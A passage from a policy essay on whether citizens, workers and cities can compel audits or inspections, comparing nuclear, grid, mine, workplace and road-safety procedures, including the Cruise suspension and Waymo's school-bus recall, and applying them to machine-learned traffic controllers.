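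The Inspector General's auditors also examined how the NRC handled petitions. The NRC had promised in 2003 to assess the process periodically, but the auditors found no sign that it had. Staff told them that the criteria for accepting a petition were subjective. One criterion allowed staff to reject a petition if a "proceeding" was underway, but didn't clearly define the term. In the auditors' sample, staff had issued two proposed decisions late, one by 23 days and the other by 56. Some petitioners complained of a conflict of interest, because the staff who had made a decision also reviewed petitions that challenged it. The NRC accepted both of the auditors' recommendations, to assess the process and to clarify the criteria. It revised its directive in 2019 and now assesses the process every three years.

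The Inspector General criticised the NRC again in 2020, over a petition about the Indian Point plant in New York. The inquiry concluded that the review board "did not accurately communicate its analytical work performed", and a team of experts then recommended four changes to the petition process. In the NRC's *Differing View*, some of the staff who ran the process disagree, arguing that one board had gone wrong while more than 200 others had not, that the NRC had only just revised its rules, and that the experts had spent two months on the question without attending a board meeting. The objection about timing is reasonable. The comparison with 200 other boards is less convincing, because it comes from the people responsible for the process, and the auditors in 2017 had selected only four cases for closer review.

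### The power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the US transmission grid and enforces them with help from regional bodies such as Texas RE. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the standards and supervises NERC. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act lets FERC, on its own motion or "upon complaint", order NERC to propose a new or modified standard or order a company to comply with an existing one. Rule 206 of FERC's procedures requires a complaint to identify and explain the alleged violation and state the remedy the complainant wants. Section 215 sets no deadline for an answer.

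Michael Mabee, a private citizen who campaigns for a more secure grid, has tried this route several times. In January 2020 he filed a complaint about the standard for protecting important substations from physical attack. He cited, among other things, the small number of violations on file as a sign that nobody was enforcing the standard. FERC rejected the complaint 132 days later in its *Order Denying Complaint* (2020). It reasoned that the small number didn't justify that conclusion because another explanation was "equally plausible" (quoted in the Secure the Grid Coalition's *FERC Denies Grid Physical Security Complaint, BUT…*), presumably that companies were obeying the standard.

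FERC's logic is sound, but a low count of violations can result from either good compliance or poor inspection, and an outsider can't tell which. Auditing a sample of substations could show which it is. FERC treated the ambiguity as a reason to deny the complaint, but it could also have been a reason to investigate.

Mabee next complained in May 2020 that the standard for cyber security in the grid's supply chain did not match a recent presidential order or leading federal guidance (Mabee, 2020). FERC denied the complaint after 143 days, in a second *Order Denying Complaint* (2020).

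Michael Mabee came closest to demanding an audit in 2021, after winter weather caused large power failures in Texas. He argued that either companies had not followed the mandatory standards or the standards were ineffective. He asked FERC to direct NERC and Texas RE to investigate whether every company registered with Texas RE had complied, according to a law firm's summary, Balch & Bingham's *FERC Denies Complaint of Michael Mabee* (2021). Mabee's *FERC Dismisses Texas Grid Collapse Complaint* (2021) put the toll at more than 150 deaths and noted that similar failures had happened in 1989 and 2011.

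FERC denied the complaint within three months. The dilemma was a good reason to ask questions, but without a named company or a broken rule, it was a weak basis for an accusation. FERC and NERC had also opened a joint inquiry into the failures, but they chose what it covered, and Mabee had no say in it.

Organisations have fared no better. In 2026 FERC denied a complaint by the Center for Security Policy and the Secure the Grid Coalition about solar storms, which can drive damaging currents through transformers. One commissioner agreed with the denial in a separate statement, noting that NERC was already on the fourth version of its standard for such storms (FERC, 2026).

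A complaint can also go directly to NERC. In its response to Mabee's first complaint, NERC pointed to its Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program, which includes spot checks and investigations. A complaint can prompt NERC or a regional body to inspect a utility in either of these ways, but does not oblige it to. FERC ordered no inspections in response to any of these four complaints.

### Courts and refusals

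A petitioner whom an agency has turned down usually cannot get a court to review the refusal. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court established a general presumption that courts cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, challenged NHTSA's refusal to reopen an investigation into Ford cars built between 1966 and 1979, calling it arbitrary. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the group in *Center for Auto Safety v. Elizabeth H. Dole, Secretary, Department of Transportation* (1988), with Chief Judge Wald dissenting. GAO, Congress's audit office, explained in 1990 that the court had applied *Heckler* and found the refusal inherently unreviewable.

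The same presumption protects the NRC. The group Public Watchdogs asked it to suspend the dismantling of the San Onofre plant in California because of concerns about spent fuel, and sued when it refused. The Ninth Circuit's *Public Watchdogs v. Usnrc* (2021) allows a petitioner to overcome the presumption by showing either that the agency has adopted a policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its legal duties, or that the law contains "meaningful standards" for judging the refusal. Public Watchdogs could show neither, and the court dismissed the case without deciding whether the group's criticisms were valid. The ruling is not a binding precedent, but it follows the Supreme Court closely.

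Under the second exception, the vaguer an agency's criteria are, the less a court has to apply, so the loose wording that frustrated NRC staff also helps shield their refusals. The Center for Auto Safety lost even though NHTSA's test of a "reasonable possibility" might look like a standard. Anyone drafting an audit right for learned controllers could avoid this problem by setting a numerical threshold. If the duty to audit arises only when peak delay on a named stretch has risen by at least a fifth, a judge can check whether it has.

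Courts do review some refusals. Anyone whose interest may be affected by an amendment to a nuclear license can request a hearing, and can go to court if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refuses. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace used this route after the NRC repeatedly let the owner of Diablo Canyon postpone removing Capsule B, one of several capsules that engineers remove and test to monitor the condition of a reactor vessel there. Nobody had removed and tested a capsule from that vessel for about two decades. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the Ninth Circuit judges wrote that they shared the group's safety concerns, but they ruled against it because the latest postponement had not amended the license. A hearing right tied to permits could likewise fail to cover the retraining of a learned controller.

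For the grid, the Federal Power Act lets a losing party ask FERC to rehear the case and then appeal to a federal court. A complainant who asked the court to order an investigation could still face the *Heckler* presumption.

| | Vehicle defects | Nuclear plants | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Any interested person | Any person | The statute says only "upon complaint"; citizens and advocacy groups have filed |
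| What to include | Facts, the order wanted, name and address | Facts and the action wanted | The alleged violation and the remedy wanted |
| Time limit | 120 days | "A reasonable time", plus internal goals | None in section 215 |
| Time actually taken | Three years for the Lakafossis petition | 16 months for Diablo Canyon | Under five months for each of Mabee's complaints |
| If the agency agrees | It investigates the alleged defect | It starts a proceeding on the license or takes other action | It can order compliance or a new standard |
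| If it refuses | It publishes its reasons | It gives written reasons | It issues a public order |
| Court review of a refusal | Barred by the 1988 ruling | Presumed unavailable | Possible, but doubtful for a refusal to investigate |

Under all three procedures, a wide range of people can file a petition and get a reasoned answer, but none of the procedures gives them a right to an audit. The agency with the strictest legal deadline took the longest, so a time limit without a penalty seems to do little to speed up a decision. Petitioners can sometimes sue over unreasonable delay, but winning would only get them a quicker decision, which could still be a refusal.

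### The case for discretion

Agencies have a respectable argument for keeping control of their own investigations. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Heckler* that an agency must consider both whether a violation has occurred and whether its staff would achieve more on another case. A judge who sees one petition can't easily weigh it against the work the agency would have to drop. Ginsberg made a related point, telling the NRC that it "should not be largely reliant on citizens to oversee safety". People petition about what they notice or fear, and a regulator who had to investigate every petition would spend less time on dangers outsiders hadn't noticed.

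It is less clear how much staff time petitions take. Some NRC employees told the Inspector General's auditors that they had spent more than 150 hours on a single petition. But 412 petitions in about 43 years is fewer than ten a year. If five people each spent 150 hours on each of ten petitions a year, the total would be 7,500 hours, roughly the annual work of four full-time employees. This estimate covers only reading and answering petitions, and full investigations would take far more time. Still, it suggests that a large regulator has enough staff to answer petitions carefully. The auditors also found that the NRC lacked a complete view of the time it spent on petitions, which weakens any argument that it has too few resources to answer them.

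The petitioners' strongest argument concerns the quality of the answers they receive. An official who knows that a petitioner cannot have a refusal reviewed by the commissioners or a court has less reason to engage with the evidence. In the Indian Point inquiry, an Inspector General found that a board had misdescribed its own analysis, which a petitioner could not have discovered by reading the board's account.

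Courts could review an agency's answer to a petition while leaving the agency to choose what it investigates. A judge would check whether the reply came on time and addressed the facts submitted, and could send back an inadequate one. Under such a rule, NHTSA might have had to explain how data showing that cars responded correctly to their drivers' inputs answered a claim about drivers' habits, but it would not have had to open an investigation. Replies would become longer and more defensive. NRC staff who opposed the 2020 reforms feared an "overly prescriptive process", and the prospect of a lawsuit over every refusal would make the process more prescriptive. An independent reviewer with a short deadline might do the same job with less burden on the agency.

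The argument for discretion also depends on who has that discretion. NHTSA and the NRC each oversee many companies and have to choose among them. At the freeway exit in the Reward Report, Caltrans runs the controller, so a petition from Emeryville would ask it to investigate itself. Caltrans might refuse because it is short of engineers, but it might equally refuse out of embarrassment, and the refusal letter would look the same either way. NRC petitioners complained about a milder conflict of interest, in which the staff who had made a decision were also judging the challenge to it.

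## Inspections that workers and their representatives can demand

A miner in the United States can compel a government inspection, which none of those petitioners could do. Most other private-sector employees have a weaker version of the same right. Both groups send the request to a regulator that doesn't run the workplace, so they avoid the problem Emeryville would face if it asked Caltrans to investigate itself.

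### How a miner gets an inspection

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), a part of the Department of Labor, must inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. Section 103(g) of the Mine Act deals with hazards that appear in between. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping*, a request works as follows:

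1. The miners' representative, or any miner if the mine has no representative, has reasonable grounds to believe that the mine is violating the Act or a mandatory safety standard, or that an imminent danger exists.
2. That person gives MSHA a signed notice in writing.
3. MSHA gives the mine's operator a copy by the time the inspection starts, or immediately if the notice describes an imminent danger. The copy omits the name of the requester and of any miner the notice mentions.
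4. MSHA carries out a special inspection "as soon as possible".
5. If the inspector finds a violation, the operator receives a citation with a deadline for fixing it. If MSHA finds no violation or danger, it must tell the requester so in writing.

If an inspector refuses to issue a citation, whoever requested the inspection can ask for an informal review, and MSHA must then give written reasons for its final decision.

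A miner's notice leads straight to an inspection, without the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) first having to decide whether the matter deserves its time. The Diablo Canyon petitioners, by contrast, waited months just for their petition to be accepted.

Congress gave this right to miners' representatives in 1969. In 1977 it extended the right to individual miners at mines without a representative, and added the protection of names and the written reply. A miner whose representative won't act still has no right under section 103(g). That miner can complain informally, as can people who don't work at the mine, but the Act doesn't entitle them to a reply.

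### The weaker right in other workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act) in most other private workplaces. Section 8(f) of the OSH Act is very similar to the Mine Act's provision. Both use the phrase "reasonable grounds", but the Mine Act requires the miner to have such grounds, while the OSH Act requires the labor secretary, in practice an OSHA official, to find that they exist before anyone inspects.

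| | Mine Act | OSH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The miners' representative, or any miner where there is none | Employees or their representative |
| What the notice alleges | A violation of the Act or a mandatory standard, or an imminent danger | A violation of a standard that threatens physical harm, or an imminent danger |
| Who must have or find reasonable grounds | The requester | The agency |
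| Requester's name | The agency always withholds it from the operator | The agency withholds it on request |
| Speed | "As soon as possible" | "As soon as practicable" |
| Negative answer | Written, after an inspection | Written, possibly without an inspection |

Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, a formal complaint needs the signature of one current employee or one representative. OSHA normally starts an inspection within five working days of a formal complaint about a serious hazard. If it decides not to inspect, it must explain why and tell the complainant how to have the decision reviewed.

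The manual lets unions, lawyers, members of the clergy, social workers, spouses and nonprofit groups sign a complaint as an employee's representative, as long as they are genuinely acting for that person. The employee should generally have requested or at least approved the complaint.

OSHA handles less serious complaints by letter. If an unsigned complaint meets none of the manual's criteria for an inspection, OSHA tells the employer what the complaint alleges and asks for a reply, normally within five working days. It encourages the employer to investigate at once and to send any measurements or photographs. The complainant then learns what the employer said. A current employee who disagrees can say so in a signed letter, which turns the matter into a formal complaint. If the employer doesn't reply, or replies inadequately, OSHA schedules an inspection.

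This is a working example of the staged procedure proposed above for learned controllers. The deadline is also enforced to some extent, unlike the time limit for vehicle-defect petitions, because OSHA is likely to inspect an employer who ignores its letter.

The procedure depends on complainants being able to tell whether the reply is true. A worker who reads that the ventilation is fixed can walk over and check, but Emeryville's residents would need the freeway controller's data to check a reply about it.

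### How much workers use these rights

MSHA investigated more than 7,500 complaints from miners and others between 2012 and 2014, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Can Improve How It Responds to and Tracks Hazardous Condition Complaints* (2016). That is about 2,500 a year, compared with fewer than ten petitions a year to the nuclear regulator. The promise of an inspection probably explains only part of the difference, since miners face the hazards every day and can complain by telephone.

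According to OSHA, 6,664 of its 30,273 inspections in fiscal year 2025 were responses to complaints. That share has stayed between 20% and 24% since 2020, but the number of complaint inspections has fallen 19% from its peak of 8,221 in 2023. Workers may have complained less, or OSHA may have answered more complaints by letter instead of inspecting. OSHA also lost more than 180 inspectors in the year to September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026). Under the OSH Act, a shortage of inspectors can lead to slower inspections and more letters. MSHA has less freedom to delay inspections or replace them with letters.

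The Inspector General's auditors found that MSHA had trouble consistently meeting the Mine Act's requirements for complaints. The six districts they visited all handled complaints differently. One aimed to finish within 10 business days, three allowed up to 30 calendar days, and the other two had no target beyond "as soon as possible", which is all the statute requires.

Notice of imminent dangers was usually fairly quick. Five of the districts told mine operators directly, in an average of 40 minutes by the auditors' count. The sixth went through a field office and took 47 minutes. But the auditors excluded four cases as outliers, in which the operator waited between 285 and 2,700 minutes (45 hours). These delays matter more than the average because an imminent danger could kill someone before anyone fixes it. Joseph Main, then the head of MSHA, objected to the recommendation for standard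 completion targets. According to Safety+Health's *MSHA needs to improve consistency in recording and addressing complaints*, he said that MSHA had so far that year begun investigating every imminent-danger complaint under section 103(g) within a day.

Many complaints were also hard to use. The auditors reviewed 317, 241 of which came through a call centre. Thirty of those lacked enough detail, such as which machine was faulty or where it was. One caller mentioned unsafe trucks without saying which trucks. Another advised MSHA to "bring about five or six inspectors and you will see for yourself". The call centre's contractor admitted that its staff generally had no mining experience, and the auditors found in test calls that the staff often failed to ask obvious follow-up questions.

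Vague complaints take longer to inspect because inspectors have to search a larger part of the mine. Field staff told the auditors that complaints take precedence over regular inspections, since MSHA must inspect every one, and that some complaints turned out not to concern a real hazard. So the strongest form of the right does have the drawback that defenders of agency discretion fear. But much of the problem comes from poor intake questions, which a regulator can improve without weakening the right. In its questionnaire, OSHA asks callers where the hazard is, on which shift it occurs, how often people are exposed to it and whether there have been near misses. For a traffic controller, a regulator could ask for the lane, the time of day, the type of vehicle and what the driver saw.

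### Going along on the inspection

Both Acts give the employer's representative and a representative authorised by the workers an opportunity to accompany the inspector. In mines, the workers' representative can also attend the meetings before and after the inspection. A representative who works at the mine loses no pay for this time, but the OSH Act's section on inspections has no such guarantee. Where the workers have no representative, the inspector must consult a reasonable number of them.

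The right to accompany an inspector lets people who work in a place every day point out problems the inspector would miss, such as a machine guard that workers remove on the night shift. It also lets workers see how thorough the inspection was. The Indian Point petitioners had no such check on the nuclear regulator's review.

The main dispute is over whether an outsider can represent workers during an inspection. Before 2024, OSHA's rule was that the workers' representative would generally be an employee, with an exception for people with special skills, such as safety engineers. OSHA (2024) changed the rule to allow any third party, if the inspector judges that there is good cause why that person is reasonably necessary to the inspection. OSHA had introduced a similar policy in a 2013 interpretation letter. Bloomberg Government's *States Caught in Crosshairs of Biden-Era Worker Inspection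 Suit* (2025) reports that a federal judge questioned in 2017 whether OSHA could do this without a formal rule, and that the first Trump administration then withdrew the letter.

The new rule took effect on May 31, 2024. Twelve business groups had already sued to overturn it in *Chamber of Commerce v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (National Association of Manufacturers), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) lists the case as pending. Lawyers expected the second Trump administration to repeal the rule, but the law firm Orr & Reno's (2026) list of the 30 items on OSHA's July 2026 regulatory agenda does not include a repeal.

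States that run their own workplace safety programmes must have rules at least as effective as the federal rule. Michigan and Kentucky have adopted matching rules, according to the law firm Sidley's *Walk Like a CSHO* (2026). California proposed one in February 2026 and was still revising it in July. National Law Review's *Cal/OSHA Opens Comment Period on Proposed Modifications to ‘Walkaround Rule’* (2026) describes the proposal, under which the inspector would settle disputes over who may come and could send away anyone who disrupted the inspection.

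The Californian proposal also protects trade secrets in a way that would cause trouble if lawmakers copied it for software. In an area that contains trade secrets, the employer could insist that the workers' representative be an employee assigned to that area or someone the employer approves. In a factory, this might close one room to outsiders. With a learned controller, the operator could call the whole policy and reward function a trade secret, and could then bar outside experts from the only part of the system that requires an expert.

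### Protection from retaliation

Withholding a complainant's name helps only if the employer can't guess it. A notice about one machine on one shift may point to two or three people, so OSHA's manual tells staff not to give the employer any information that would identify the complainant. Workers also need protection in case the employer identifies them anyway.

Under section 11(c) of the OSH Act, employers may not dismiss or otherwise punish a worker for complaining to OSHA or taking part in an inspection. The worker has 30 days to report the retaliation, and only the labor secretary can take the employer to court. Section 105(c) of the Mine Act gives miners stronger protection. They have 60 days to report retaliation, and a miner whose complaint isn't frivolous can get the job back while the case continues, which matters to someone who can't afford months without pay.

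The Mine Act also protects representatives. In *SOL (MSHA) v. Benjamin Coal* (1987), a company had refused to let the miners' chosen representatives accompany an inspector. A judge at the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission found that this violated both the right to accompany and the ban on discrimination, even though the union involved didn't represent the miners in collective bargaining. The company had to stop blocking the representatives, post the decision where miners could read it, and pay a penalty of only $100.

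### Bargaining tools

Employers object that unions use safety rights for other purposes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the 2024 rule lets union organisers into workplaces that have no union. It says that some organisers have publicly admitted this is the aim, and that one union called the rule "potentially huge!" Todd Logsdon, a lawyer at a firm that represents employers, told Bloomberg Government that the rule does nothing for safety and is "all about assisting organized labor with organizing campaigns".

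Unions probably do hope that OSHA's rule on third-party representatives will help them get organisers into workplaces. But in the rule's first 20 months or so, Sidley, which advises employers, saw "little to no use" of it by federal OSHA. Carmen Martino, an OSHA expert at Rutgers University, had predicted this, because the inspector still decides who comes along. According to a post on JD Supra, a congressional committee asked OSHA for evidence that workers had requested a third-party representative and been refused, and OSHA answered that it did not track this. So there is little evidence that the rule has let organisers in or that workers needed it.

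In a case brought by the Thunder Basin coal company (text on Justia), a federal appeals court found that the Mine Act doesn't address whether outside union staff can represent miners at a non-union mine, or whether a representative must care only about health and safety. The court left both questions to the agency, as long as the agency's reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so the Texas court will have to interpret the OSH Act for itself.

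A complainant's mixed motives do little harm to the inspection. If a union reports a missing machine guard in the week of pay talks, the inspector can still check whether the guard is missing, and will not issue a citation if it is in place. OSHA also requires the inspection to relate to the alleged hazard unless the inspector has probable cause to go further.

The more serious danger is that a union will agree to keep quiet about a real hazard in return for higher pay. City councils face a similar temptation. Under OSHA's manual, once an inquiry has begun, the agency must not close the complaint until it has verified that the employer has fixed the hazard, so a private deal doesn't end the matter. A rule for learned controllers could similarly give whoever receives a demand control over it, so that the requester couldn't withdraw it as part of a deal. A council could still make such a deal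 before filing a demand, which is a reason to give the right to more than one kind of holder.

### Representatives who inspect or stop work themselves

In Britain and Sweden, workers' representatives can sometimes act without waiting for an official. Under British regulations from 1977, safety representatives appointed by a recognised union can inspect the workplace every three months if they give the employer written notice. They can inspect sooner if working conditions change substantially, for instance because the employer has installed new machinery. For a learned controller, a substantial change could include a new reward function. The representatives can also see safety documents that the employer must keep.

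Swedish safety delegates have more power. Under the Work Environment Act, a delegate can ask the employer in writing for a safety measure or an investigation. If the employer doesn't answer promptly or fails to do what is needed, the delegate can take the request to the Work Environment Authority, which must decide whether to issue an order. If a job poses an immediate and serious danger to life or health and the employer won't act, the delegate can halt the work until the authority decides.

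The power to stop work suits a dangerous trench better than a traffic controller. Stopping work in a trench ends the danger, but turning off the I-24 policy would leave the traffic on the road, and engineers would presumably go back to the older rule, which warned of slow traffic less reliably. A mistaken halt could therefore cause crashes. It would make more sense to let an outsider freeze the current version, so that the operator couldn't release a new one until somebody had looked into the complaint. But freezing would be the wrong remedy if the current version were causing the harm, so someone with access to the test results would have to choose between a freeze and a shutdown.

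### Software that manages people

Some learned controllers manage workers directly. A delivery platform's software may decide which courier gets each order, how much the job pays and whose account to suspend. If it learns to give more orders to the fastest couriers, each assignment may be easy to justify. But couriers who notice the pattern may start running red lights, and the software will then learn from their faster times.

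The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) requires each platform to evaluate, at least every two years, how decisions made or supported by its automated systems affect the people who work through the platform, including their working conditions and equal treatment. Workers' representatives must be involved in the evaluation and receive the results. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, or that decisions have infringed people's rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may include changing or discontinuing the system. The directive also bars platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health.

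The representatives can get help from an expert of their choice if they need it to examine a matter and form an opinion. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country concerned must pay for the expert, as long as the cost is proportionate. National law may limit how often representatives can ask for an expert.

This is an unusually complete set of rights, with a fixed schedule, a role for the people affected, an expert and a consequence. However, the platform carries out the evaluation itself, and "involvement" could mean anything from choosing the questions to reading a draft. Representatives also can't use this provision to demand an early evaluation. If the software starts rewarding dangerous riding a month after an evaluation, the next may be 23 months away, although representatives can ask for information about the system in the meantime. The right to a paid expert seems to depend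 on employment status, so a platform that treats its couriers as self-employed may avoid the cost until someone successfully challenges that classification.

Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. The evaluations run on a two-year cycle, so the first full round under those laws may not finish before late 2028. It will therefore be some time before anyone can judge whether the representatives' involvement changes the software.

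Works councils in Germany, which employees elect to represent them within a company, can call in outside experts at the employer's expense. They normally have to show that the expert is necessary, but since 2021 the Works Constitution Act has treated an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI as part of its duties. The council and the employer must still agree on who the expert is and what the work will cost.

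Under the German rule, a works council doesn't have to prove that it needs an expert. This helps because a council with no programmers can hardly explain what is wrong with a scheduling system before somebody has examined it. The expert is an adviser to the council, not an auditor, and what the expert can learn depends on the information the employer has to give the council.

### From the workplace to the road

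Residents and drivers have no elected representative, but this is probably the smallest obstacle. The Mine Act lets a single miner act where there is no representative, and OSHA accepts a priest or a charity as a representative if the worker approves. A road agency's regulator could do the same for residents and drivers.

An employer's duty of care would be harder to do without. Mine operators and employers must keep workplaces safe, and detailed standards define what that means, so an inspector responding to a complaint can compare the conditions with the rule. Caltrans's controller may have broken no rule by sending trucks through Emeryville. If lawmakers copied section 103(g) word for word and gave it to residents, an inspector might come promptly, find no violation and no imminent danger, and send a letter saying so. The law would have to either make an unexplained change above a stated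 size a ground for inspection or hold the operator to published limits. Workers face a similar problem, because a scheduling system can wear people out without violating any particular safety standard.

A workplace also has boundaries, so an inspector knows where to go and the law can define who belongs inside. The harm from a traffic controller may appear miles from the signs or the exit, and the logs that could explain it may be on a server somewhere else. An inspector who visited one place on one day would find trucks on a street and nothing to connect them with the software. The duty would have to cover the system and its effects, wherever they appear. This makes each examination larger and strengthens the argument for letting the regulator judge the grounds first, as OSHA does.

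The Mine Act's automatic inspection could still suit a few cases. A transit agency or fire service that reported an imminent danger, such as a controller repeatedly slowing traffic across the entrance to a fire station, shouldn't have to wait for an official to decide whether its grounds were reasonable. Such bodies are few and easy to identify, and they have little reason to invent an emergency. For slower harms and a wider public, OSHA's five-day letter would cost less. Small cities that can't afford an analyst could be helped by a version of the platform directive's rule on experts, with the operator of a large system paying for the expert and the regulator capping the bill.

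A right to request an audit confidentially, combined with the Mine Act's provision for reinstating workers fired in retaliation, would probably be worth more to the operator's own staff than to people living beside the road, who seldom risk their jobs by complaining about a traffic signal. Staff who watch the signs all day, as they do at the Nashville traffic management centre, may notice a fault long before residents have counted enough trucks to prove one, and they know which logs to ask for. They would be less likely to notice trouble in a city that their cameras don't cover.

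## Road incidents: investigators, cities and robotaxi operators

On public roads, official attention usually follows an event, such as a crash or a video that spreads online. The people affected may be strangers to each other, unlike workers complaining about a place where they spend every day. The most thorough American examination of such an event is an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that finds causes and recommends improvements but doesn't regulate.

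### Who gets a seat in an accident investigation

The NTSB must investigate civil aviation accidents, but it chooses which highway accidents to investigate. Anyone can suggest a case, but no member of the public can require the agency to take it. Once the agency opens an investigation, it may invite others to join as parties, though only the Federal Aviation Administration has a right to be one, and only in air accidents. The agency's rules limit this role to people, companies, public agencies and associations whose employees, functions, activities or products were involved, and who can supply qualified technical staff. A party's engineers help to gather the facts, and the party can propose findings.

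The NTSB's rules bar lawyers from representing a party, along with anyone who represents claimants or insurers. An injured pedestrian therefore cannot be a party, while the company whose car hit her usually is. The practical reason is that the company knows how to read the car's data, while a claimant's lawyer would be looking for evidence to use in court. The NTSB can also expel a party. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had published information about the crash before investigators had vetted it.

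After the final report, a party or anyone else with a direct interest in the investigation can petition the NTSB to reconsider its findings. The petition must present new evidence or show that the findings are wrong. The pedestrian may qualify, but by then other people have decided which evidence to collect.

International aviation rules give some countries the right to take part in another country's crash investigation, even if the investigating country would rather exclude them. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes must investigate. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may each appoint a representative, who can visit the scene, examine the evidence and make submissions. A country whose citizens died or were seriously injured may send an expert with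 narrower rights.

A similar rule for learned controllers could give the right to join an investigation to the city where the system runs, the state that licensed it and any city where its effects appeared. Emeryville would have qualified on the last ground. But Annex 13 gives its rights to governments, and it works because an aircraft crash is obvious. The trucks in Emeryville would not have prompted an investigation, so there would have been none to join.

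### San Francisco's objections

San Francisco tried to use the state permit system to slow the expansion of robotaxis. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, asked the commission to let them charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. The city's transport agencies protested. They wanted the companies to expand in stages and report more fully on cars that blocked streets.

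By August 2023 the fire department had recorded 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work. On August 10 the commission still approved both requests, by three votes to one. The city asked the commission to suspend the approvals and rehear the cases. In December the city challenged the Waymo decision in court, but Waymo's cars stayed on the road.

San Francisco therefore had a right to be heard and to get a reasoned decision, but only about a permit. It couldn't require anyone to examine the cars already on the road. Its evidence came largely from firefighters' written accounts, because federal crash reporting doesn't cover a fire engine stuck behind a stopped car.

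A week after the vote, a Cruise car and a fire engine collided. The crash led to more action than 55 reports had. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while officials looked into recent incidents, and Cruise agreed.

### The Cruise suspension

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. According to the DMV, Cruise met with department officials the next day and showed them video that ended at the first stop. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety.

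A law firm that Cruise hired later reported that employees had tried to play the whole video for regulators, that a bad internet connection had probably interfered, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging out loud. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide within days of the suspension, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The DMV suspended Cruise 75 days after the commission's vote, over a pedestrian's injuries and a missing piece of video. San Francisco had complained mostly about cars blocking streets and emergency scenes, so the suspension did little to show that the city had been right. If the car had stayed where it first stopped, Cruise would probably have continued to operate, and the city would have been no closer to getting anyone to examine the problem it had documented. Waymo kept its permits, although the fire department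 had similar complaints about it.

### Nineteen school buses in Austin

Waymo's cars rely heavily on machine learning, for example to predict what other road users will do. On September 22, 2025, one of them drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA, the federal vehicle regulator, opened an investigation on October 17. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), lists only that incident and gives "Media Reports" as the prompt. NHTSA staff reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

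The Atlanta incident led the Austin school district in Texas to check its own bus cameras. A district police officer said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the bus drivers had reported nothing, but the videos showed Waymo cars repeatedly passing stopped buses.

The timeline below combines the district's counts with Waymo's chronology from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The October count comes from NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, and the January count from Education Week (2026).

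| Date | Event | District's count |
|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2025 | The district asks Waymo to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in outstanding fines | 12 |
| October 30 | A Waymo safety committee approves a software fix | |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars | |
| November 20 | The district demands that Waymo stop driving at school bus hours | 19 |
| November 24 | NHTSA asks Waymo whether it will comply and whether it plans a recall | |
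| December 2 | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall | |
| December 3 | NHTSA sends Waymo a formal request for information | |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles | |
| January 23, 2026 | The NTSB opens its own investigation | 23 |

In November, Austin ISD's lawyers demanded in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. They wanted confirmation the same day. They wrote that one car had passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

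Five of the 19 violations came after November 5, when Waymo told the district that software updates were in place. According to Waymo's chronology, installation only began that day, so some of those five cars may still have had the old software. If so, Waymo's assurance was premature, which is a different fault from an ineffective update.

Waymo declined to stop because it considered the fixes sufficient and believed its cars now handled such encounters better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Staying off the road for more than eight hours a day was a lot to ask, and no driver could honestly give the guarantee the district wanted. But the district had few milder options, because Texas law bars local bodies from regulating automated vehicles. It could only fine individual violations, send letters and threaten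 to sue.

### What the regulator could get and the district could not

The district's letter had no legal force, but NHTSA followed up on it. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations cited the district's 19 incidents and asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating during those hours, as the district had requested, or planned to (Topka, 2025).

The formal request nine days later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), had 12 parts. NHTSA asked for video of each incident, including at least the 30 seconds before and after it. It also asked for renderings of the path the car had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users, and for recordings of any remote staff who had helped. Waymo had to list every relevant software change since March 2020 and any it expected to make in the next 120 days. Failing to answer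 could cost Waymo $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million.

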